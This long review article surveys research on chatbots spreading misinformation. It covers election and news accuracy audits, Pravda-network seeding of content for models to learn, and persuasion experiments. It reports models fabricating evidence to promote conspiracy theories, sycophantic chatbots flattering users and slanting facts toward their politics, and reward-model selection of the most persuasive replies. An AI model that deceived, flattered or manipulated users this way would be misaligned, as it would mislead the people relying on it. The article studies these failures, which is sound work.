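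On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot rejected the premise. Meta AI did worse on the claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks.

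For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the narrative at all. A search page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. Both standards are lenient, because a search page passes with one sound link, even if nobody would click on it, and a chatbot passes with a muddled answer. The result is good evidence that chatbots fail in this most serious way no more often than search engines, at least for state propaganda in English.

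AI summaries debunked most of the narratives, but at a lower rate than the chatbots, and they failed to challenge a narrative more often than the search links did. Google's AI Overview debunked the narrative most of the time and appeared for all but three queries. Bing's summaries failed to debunk the narrative most of the time but appeared for fewer than half of the queries. DuckDuckGo's summaries fell between the two on both measures. Users who were only looking for links may scrutinise a summary less than a chatbot's answer, so this weakness could matter more than its size suggests.

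Google objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" and unrepresentative. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism and said it continuously fixes answers that users flag. Microsoft said that its answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. After NPR shared the queries that had failed on Bing, they no longer produced a summary. Google is probably right that few people ask why Ukraine bombed a monastery, but the same objection applies to the search results, so it does little to weaken the comparison between them and the chatbots.

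NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis on AI Overviews in general, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabrications, and the rest lacked citations. Google responded that an overview sometimes combines several pages or goes beyond what the user asked. An unsupported claim may well be true, but readers can't confirm it by following the links.

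### Questions about elections

Before coding the chatbots' answers about voting, the ISD team used official sources to compile a reference answer to every practical question, including the deadlines, exceptions and pending changes a voter would need. Of the English answers, 16% were correct but incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The team judged that the outdated and inaccurate answers, about 12% in all, could meaningfully mislead a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Muse Spark 61%.

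De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were the subject of lawsuits, so they warn against reading the results as typical of the country. They also ran each prompt only once, and a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English.

A larger study, by the US non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, used more natural questions, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. It put them to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. Its second interim report covers 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races. The organisation's founder reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong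 on a stated fact. Errors in 5.9% of the logistics answers could have made somebody miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had collected some answers through an API, a connection for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The organisation replied that it had compared API and web answers and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. ISD's study has the same limitation for five of its six models.

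The 90% figure comes from Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots with the help of experts. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, written by one of Forum AI's experts, explains that an answer could fail for a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet. Although the Anchor Change article has the headline "The tools are wrong 90% of the time", nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error, so more than half must have failed on bias or sourcing alone.

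*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in The Washington Post's test of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, the chatbots could not find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong. Out of 100 attempts, that would be 48 with no district, about 11 with the wrong one and 41 with the right one. The article's subheading, "a nearly 48-percent error rate", is another example of a misleading headline because it describes missing answers as errors. A voter given no district will probably look it up elsewhere, whereas a voter given the wrong one may study the wrong candidates.

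### Answers about the news

Journalists have also graded chatbots on ordinary news questions. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists rated answers to 100 questions on seven criteria, including accuracy, attribution and impartiality. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) repeated the study in mid-2025 across several countries and languages. About 45% of answers had major problems of some kind, according to Sims in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, who also notes that chatbots are becoming more accurate. Major inaccuracies affected 20% of answers. Broadcasters might grade chatbots harshly because they compete with them for audiences, but they also know their own stories better than most graders would.

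Both BBC studies are old by the standards of this technology. A more recent analysis by the charity Full Fact, from August 2026, listed individual errors, mostly about pictures and videos. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini identified an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real, and both versions of Gemini still did so after Full Fact had published an article about the image. The list shows what kinds of mistake chatbots make, but not how often they make them.

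Full Fact's new benchmark gives a more balanced impression. The charity's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and manually graded answers to 22 of them, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were presenting old policies or figures as current and describing rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them. ISD similarly found that models reject well-known myths much more reliably than they get procedural details right.

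### Why the rates differ so much

The main figures look less contradictory next to the rules that produced them:

| Source | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Leading questions about election controversies | Affirming the claim | At most 4% for any model |
| Gardner | Common questions about voting logistics | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
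| NPR | Recent state propaganda | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Practical voting questions in ten difficult states | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| NewsGuard | False claims in that month's news | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 35% |
| Sims | General news | A major problem of any kind | About 45% |
| Bloomberg | Elections | Factual error, bias or poor sources | 90% |

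Much of the variation in these rates comes from what each study counts as a failure. Forum AI's rate falls from 90% to 36% if only factual errors count, the EBU's falls from 45% to 20% if only major inaccuracies count, and ISD's falls from 29% to 12% if answers that were only incomplete are left out.

The measured rate also depends on whether individual claims or whole answers are graded. The one-in-nine figure for AI Overviews refers to individual claims, while most audits grade whole answers. If an overview made five factual claims and each had an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, 45% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. Longer answers therefore tend to do worse in an audit that fails an answer for a single error, even if each claim is just as reliable.

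The ranking of chatbots can reverse from one task to another. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude repeated the fewest false claims, and ChatGPT repeated four times as many. In the 2026 election studies, ChatGPT did much better than Claude. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives Forum AI's scores for factual accuracy as 91.1% for ChatGPT and 58.9% for Claude. The models changed between these tests, which may explain part of the reversal. But in ISD's study, a single version of Claude affirmed misleading claims no more than 4% of the time but answered only 64% of practical questions accurately and completely. Rejecting false premises and knowing practical details, such as the current deadline for a postal ballot, seem to be separate skills.

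Timing probably explains much of the gap between NPR's results and those of NewsGuard's monthly audits. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread. Some of NPR's narratives were seven months old, so fact-checkers had had time to respond and search engines had had time to index their responses. NPR also left out the malign prompts.

The first premise depends on how often chatbots repeat false claims when answering the questions people actually ask, and no study in the table samples those questions. The autocomplete prompts come closest. Their results suggest that ordinary answers about elections contain a clear factual error perhaps one time in twenty, and more often when the question is about voting rules. Even these prompts lack the context that users add. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how answers vary between users, and told Hsu, in *Voters Are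 Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy. The audits establish that models produce false content at rates well above zero. So far, few people ask chatbots about elections. Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey from October 2026 in which 8% of US voters had used a chatbot for election information.

### Data voids and deliberate seeding

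Researchers have two main explanations for why chatbots repeat propaganda. One is the *data void*, a subject with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate what a model finds. The other is deliberate seeding, in which someone publishes false content in bulk so that models will learn it in training or retrieve it in a search.

The best-known case of seeding is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites launched in April 2022. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and NewsGuard traced at least 207 false claims to it. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that by pushing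 Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025, they repeated the network's claims about a third of the time.

The intention is therefore fairly clear, but the test is weaker evidence of an effect. The network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may have found it elsewhere, and might have repeated it if the network had never existed. Citations are better evidence, because they show that seeded pages reach answers at least sometimes. Desmarais reports that six of ten chatbots repeated the fabricated Grosu story in August 2025, and that several linked to Pravda sites as their sources. The Decoder adds that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025 and then began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media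 site.

The Grosu story also fits the data-void explanation. It began with a forged report that imitated a Romanian news outlet. Few journalists outside the region cover the politician it was about, so a chatbot would have found little to contradict it. NewsGuard explains that repeating its audits weeks later gives different results because models start to cite new debunks and reliable reporting. If the volume of propaganda were enough to make chatbots repeat a claim, a few accurate articles should make little difference. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* is also consistent with this explanation, since it recommends giving models access to a curated database of evidence.

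NPR's results suggest that chatbots are not especially exposed to seeding. Their answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. Claude was a partial exception, citing such sites more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. Bad sources may have misled the model, or there may have been few other sources on some subjects.

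The two explanations are compatible, and seeding probably depends on a lack of reliable coverage to work. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR of a working paper which found that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare claims that have equal amounts of reliable coverage but different amounts of seeded content. The effect of seeded content is harder to assess in training than in search. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, and there is no obvious reason why propaganda could not affect answers in the same way.

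Domestic groups can also practise seeding, and can do it with true information. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised US campaigns to publish more about their candidates' positions to influence chatbots' answers. Campaigns may have the most influence on the subjects their opponents attack them over. Gardner reports that when prompts repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news, partisan outlets and social media made up a larger share.

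## Whether people believe what models tell them

Audits count false answers, but a false answer misleads only people who believe it. A parent who reads in a chatbot's answer that the MMR vaccine causes autism may or may not notice that a machine wrote the text, believe the claim, turn against vaccination, and still oppose it a month later. Studies of belief measure different outcomes among these, which are easy to confuse. People can know that a chatbot wrote something and believe it anyway, or admire an argument without changing their minds. Those who do change their minds may return to their earlier views within weeks.

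### Knowing that a machine wrote the text

There is little evidence that people distrust machine-written text, so recognising it may not protect them from its errors. The arguments seem to matter more than who people think is making them. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes two sets of experiments, published in December 2025, in which chatbots changed participants' political opinions even though the researchers had told all of them that they were talking to an AI. In another experiment that Waldron mentions, a chatbot's arguments made people less convinced of conspiracy theories, including some who took it for a human expert.

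In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cite research which found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Consistent with this, when they slowed an AI system down and shortened its messages, it became less persuasive even though people rated it as more human-like.

Recognising that a message came from an AI probably matters more when someone is hiding that fact. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, warn that coordinated AI accounts can make a single health claim appear to come from many independent people. A reader who recognised the accounts as automated would at least not mistake them for public opinion.

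### Telling true claims from false ones

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people chat by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, then asked whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The participants had no particular reason to look anything up. A worried parent might have one, but DeVerna and colleagues point out that a fluent medical answer gives no sign that anything is wrong.

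Favourable ratings of a text are also poor evidence of persuasion. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people can come to view a message more positively without changing their attitude to its subject. The better experiments therefore ask for people's opinions before and after reading the message, and compare any change with that in a control group.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

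The largest such study is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025. The researchers recruited about 77,000 British adults and had them discuss political issues with one of 19 LLMs, which ranged from small open-source models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The 707 statements were balanced between left and right. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

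In the average condition, the difference was 9.4 points. If the control group's average agreement was 50, the group that talked to a chatbot would average about 59. The average would be about the same if everyone moved nine points or if a fifth of people moved 47. It also doesn't show how many people changed sides. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report this for their own experiments. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Some of those who switched would presumably have given a different answer the second time anyway.

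The study's title refers to the "levers" that someone could pull to make a chatbot more persuasive. The researchers tested several:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.3 |
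| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The second model in the third row is a *reward model*. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. According to the July 2025 preprint of the same paper, this method raised the effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Somebody could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to the largest models or the consent of the companies that run them.

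The small effect of personal information is surprising, given how much people worry about messages tailored to individual voters. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and found no clear advantage for interactive messages either. The second result conflicts with the first row of the table. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues attribute similar disagreements to the smaller scale of other recent studies, and a difference of about three points would be easy to miss in a smaller sample.

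Most of the methods that made the chatbot more persuasive also made it state more facts, or at least more claims that sounded factual. The researchers compared eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Instructing the chatbot to provide information worked best, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

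The comparison with human persuaders supports this explanation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI systems were more persuasive by 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers then limited an AI system to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, and it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

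### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

The chatbots' claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an LLM with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the settings that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

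The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the persuasion methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the study made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. A person would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate ones instead of five. Whether that person ends up better or worse informed depends on which claims they remember and how much the false ones matter.

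The evidence suggests that lies do not persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive, although this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). According to Waldron, Rand suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts to invent them.

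If Rand is right, the trade-off is a by-product of how people have made models persuasive so far, and better models might avoid it. The study contains some signs of this. Among models with the same fine-tuning, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training on earlier persuasive conversations made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the later experiments against human persuaders, some AI models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate.

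### Election candidates

People's opinions about a policy may be easier to change than their votes. In a study published in Nature, researchers had chatbots argue for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the US conversations took about six minutes.

In the American experiment, with 2,306 participants, the chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes Rand's estimate that one participant in 25 in the US, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change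 in voting intention.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), puts the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. Comparing chatbots with advertisements favours the chatbots, because a six-minute conversation is much more exposure than an advertisement, and advertisements reach people who would never agree to the conversation. The smaller effect in the US may also reflect how much Americans already knew about Trump and Harris. Earlier research cited in the *Levers* paper found that voters are easier to persuade with information about candidates they know less about. In line with this, a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced a shift of more than 10 points.

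Here too, much of the chatbots' persuasive effect came from facts, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them all to stick to facts.

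### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Experiments on political opinions are only indirect evidence about misinformation, because a person can change their mind about tax policy without coming to believe anything false. Experiments on conspiracy theories are more direct, because they measure how likely participants think a particular claim is to be true. Earlier studies had shown that LLMs can talk people out of conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can also talk people into them.

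Researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate its truth from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. Fact-checks classified 91% of the theories as false. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories just as readily, and its effects were similar, with belief rising by 11.9 points or falling by 12.9. One participant was 49% confident before the conversation that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99% confident afterwards.

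The average effects were therefore about equal. In the first experiment, the data are consistent with anything from a four-point advantage for false belief to a one-point advantage for the truth. Accurate arguments still had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In a later experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, and rose by less than nine points after they heard the case for it, with any of the four models tested. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

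When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments while still trying to persuade, its effect when arguing for a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at about 11. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model kept to its task but had only 64% of its effect without the instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall reduction largely to the model's failures to promote the theory, but on these figures those failures account for about half of the reduction.

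The remaining 4.6 points are a problem for efforts to solve misinformation by checking facts. Even without the instruction, most of the claims GPT-4o made in support of conspiracy theories were accurate. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context, as the headline about the toddler and the MMR jab does. Slanted but accurate text can also change opinions on ordinary political questions. An audit that checks only for false statements would miss most persuasion of this kind.

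Newer models differed greatly in how willing they were to mislead. Costello and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026, all of which have since been superseded, and gave them explicit permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
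| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. Of the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims changed people's beliefs the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the view that false claims don't make an argument more persuasive.

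At the end of the first experiment, participants learned in a second chatbot conversation which claims had been false, and their belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. Because the researchers had an ethical duty to correct people at once, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted. Outside an experiment, the correction might come months later or never.

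### Weeks and months later

Changes in people's opinions on policy faded considerably but did not disappear. In the *Levers* study, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained one month after participants talked to GPT-4o. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the American election experiment.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer, contacting their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. This time, 2,782 people rated the policies again. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation with an AI system therefore seems to have a small effect that lasts for months. Nobody has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which may matter more for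 people who use chatbots every day than the effect of any single conversation.

### Paid participants and ordinary users

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who agreed to take part in a study, usually for money, and had to read at least some of what the chatbot wrote. Outside a study, they could have left the chat or never started it. Vargiu and Nai add that real campaigns expose voters to competing messages. The researchers themselves take the objection seriously. The preprint of the *Levers* paper calls people's willingness to sustain demanding political discussions with an AI a "critical bottleneck", and Rand said it is hard to get people to engage with a chatbot at all.

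Participants in the *Levers* study could have stopped after two rounds of messages and still received their fee, but they averaged seven rounds over about nine minutes. This suggests they were interested, though people who sign up for surveys may be unusually patient. A 200-word message with no conversation also shifted opinions by 6 or 7 points, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on a long exchange. Some of the effect remained after several months, which one would not expect if participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

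Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested persuasion with donations. They gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and an AI system raised it by 21 pence. The donations were real, but people may give away a small windfall more readily than their own savings. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

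These replies make it hard to dismiss the effects as artefacts of the survey, but they are much weaker evidence that a campaign could reproduce the effects among voters who would rather do something else. This doubt applies less to a parent who asks a chatbot about a vaccine, because the parent chose the question and wants to read the answer.

However, the experiments also differ from the parent's situation in that the researchers told the chatbots to argue for a fixed position over several rounds. The chatbots made an average of about 6 to 37 checkable claims per conversation, depending on the study. An accidental error may be a single sentence in an otherwise accurate answer, and a sycophantic chatbot would side with the user instead of trying to change their mind. The participants in the conspiracy experiments had also picked subjects on which they were undecided. Someone with a firm view,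 or with a paediatrician to ask, might change their view less.

Regular chatbot users may also differ from the average participant. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their views more, in either direction, while people who used it often changed theirs less. Experience with chatbots may teach people to be sceptical of them, or sceptical people may find more uses for them.

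## Polarisation

Most experiments on persuasion measure how far a chatbot moves people's average opinion. Polarisation concerns the distance between people's opinions, which can change while the average stays the same. Suppose ten people rate their support for gun control from 0 to 100. Five choose 40 and five choose 60, so the average is 50. After a month of talking to chatbots that agree with them, the first five choose 20 and the others choose 80. The average is still 50, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 60. If a persuasive chatbot had instead moved all ten people up by 15 points, the average would have risen to 65 and the gap would still be 20.

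The growing gap is an example of *issue polarisation*, the movement of people's positions on a question towards opposite extremes. Researchers measure it either by the gap between groups or by extremity, the distance between a person's rating and the midpoint of the scale. Extremity is the less direct measure, because if everyone moves from 60 to 80, they all become more extreme without moving apart.

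*Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing political sides. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. A person's score is the difference between the two ratings, so someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a score of 50. The score can fall because they like their opponents more or because they like their own side less.

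Discussions of polarisation often include two other outcomes, overconfidence and a loss of shared facts. Overconfidence means being surer of a view than the evidence warrants. Researchers can easily ask people how certain they are, but they need questions with known answers to tell whether that certainty is excessive. A loss of shared facts means that opposing sides no longer agree on such things as whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Researchers can ask both sides the same factual questions, or test whether a chatbot answers those questions differently for each side. Differences in the chatbot's answers show what people might read, but not what they come to believe.

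### The case that chatbots polarise people

If two people with opposite views each consult a sycophantic chatbot, both may become more convinced that they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When tested on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

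They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The conflicts were personal rather than political, and the experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether complaining to a loyal friend would have made people just as sure of themselves.

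Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how sycophantic chatbots affect political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to a version of GPT-4o about gun control or, in the control group, about cats and dogs. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that a chatbot told to validate participants' views raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. A chatbot told to challenge them lowered extremity by 2.28 points. Participants thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they would probably not have noticed that they were in an echo chamber.

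The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, compared chatbots that supported or challenged the participant with facts with chatbots that only expressed agreement or disagreement. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on the extremity and certainty of participants' views, so an echo chamber could consist entirely of true statements. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* found something similar for ranked-choice voting, where slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes and a sycophantic tone affected them less.

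Chatbots select facts to suit the user, even when nobody tells them to. When researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil gave 21 models information about a user's politics, all of them shifted their answers towards the user's side. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* that the answers left out facts and opinions the user might dislike, without being factually incorrect. The shift was larger for public safety and the economy than for corruption and democratic institutions. Users may not have to ask about politics to get tailored answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that when ChatGPT had political statements in its memory or custom instructions, it tailored its answers even when the questions were unrelated to those statements.

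Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested ChatGPT and Grok over whole conversations. They had another LLM play users with five political identities, from populist right to anti-establishment left, who discussed immigration, elections and vaccines. The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to users on different sides and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. These differences might begin to reduce the facts that the two sides share.

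People contribute to the echo chamber through the questions they ask. In two controlled experiments, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) found that people who searched by conversing with an LLM asked more questions that favoured their existing view than people who used a conventional search engine. They also saw more one-sided information, and their opinions became more polarised. Neither adding references nor having the LLM challenge the user had much effect on this selective exposure. The models are old, but the comparison is valuable because many people would use a search engine if they had no chatbot.

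### How selective evidence can mislead a rational user

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that an agreeable chatbot could mislead even a perfectly rational person without making any false statements.

Their imaginary user gives each hypothesis h a probability and revises it with Bayes' rule when new data d arrive:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

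In words, a hypothesis gains probability if it made the data more likely than its rivals did. The conversation then goes as follows.

1. The user sees some initial evidence and gives each hypothesis a probability.
2. The user picks one hypothesis, h*, and tells the chatbot about it. The more probable a hypothesis is, the more likely the user is to pick it.
3. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and take its next example from the world as it is. A sycophantic one picks an example that one would expect to see if h* were true.
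4. The user assumes that the example came from the world, and applies Bayes' rule.

A guessing game with invented numbers illustrates the result. A hidden rule determines which sets of three numbers are allowed. The user considers two rules equally likely: "even numbers that go up by two", which allows 10 sets, and "any even numbers", which allows 100, including those 10. The true rule is "any even numbers".

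Half of all users will name the narrow rule. The sycophantic chatbot then shows them a set that fits it, such as 8-10-12. This set has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one. The odds are now ten to one in favour of the narrow rule, so these users become 91% sure of a false rule. A second example of the same kind makes them 99% sure. An unbiased chatbot would have chosen from all 100 sets, so its first example would have had a 90% chance of disproving the narrow rule.

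The other half name the broad rule, and the chatbot picks one of its 100 sets. Nine out of ten of these users see a set that breaks the narrow rule, and become certain of the truth. The tenth happens to see a set that fits both rules and becomes 91% sure of the narrow one. Averaged over everybody, the probability of the narrow rule is

0.5 × 10/11 + 0.5 × 1/10 × 10/11 = 0.5

which is where it started. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general: on average, users' belief in each hypothesis does not change. As a group, they are no closer to the truth. But every one of them is now more confident, and they have split into two camps, much like the ten people who disagreed about gun control.

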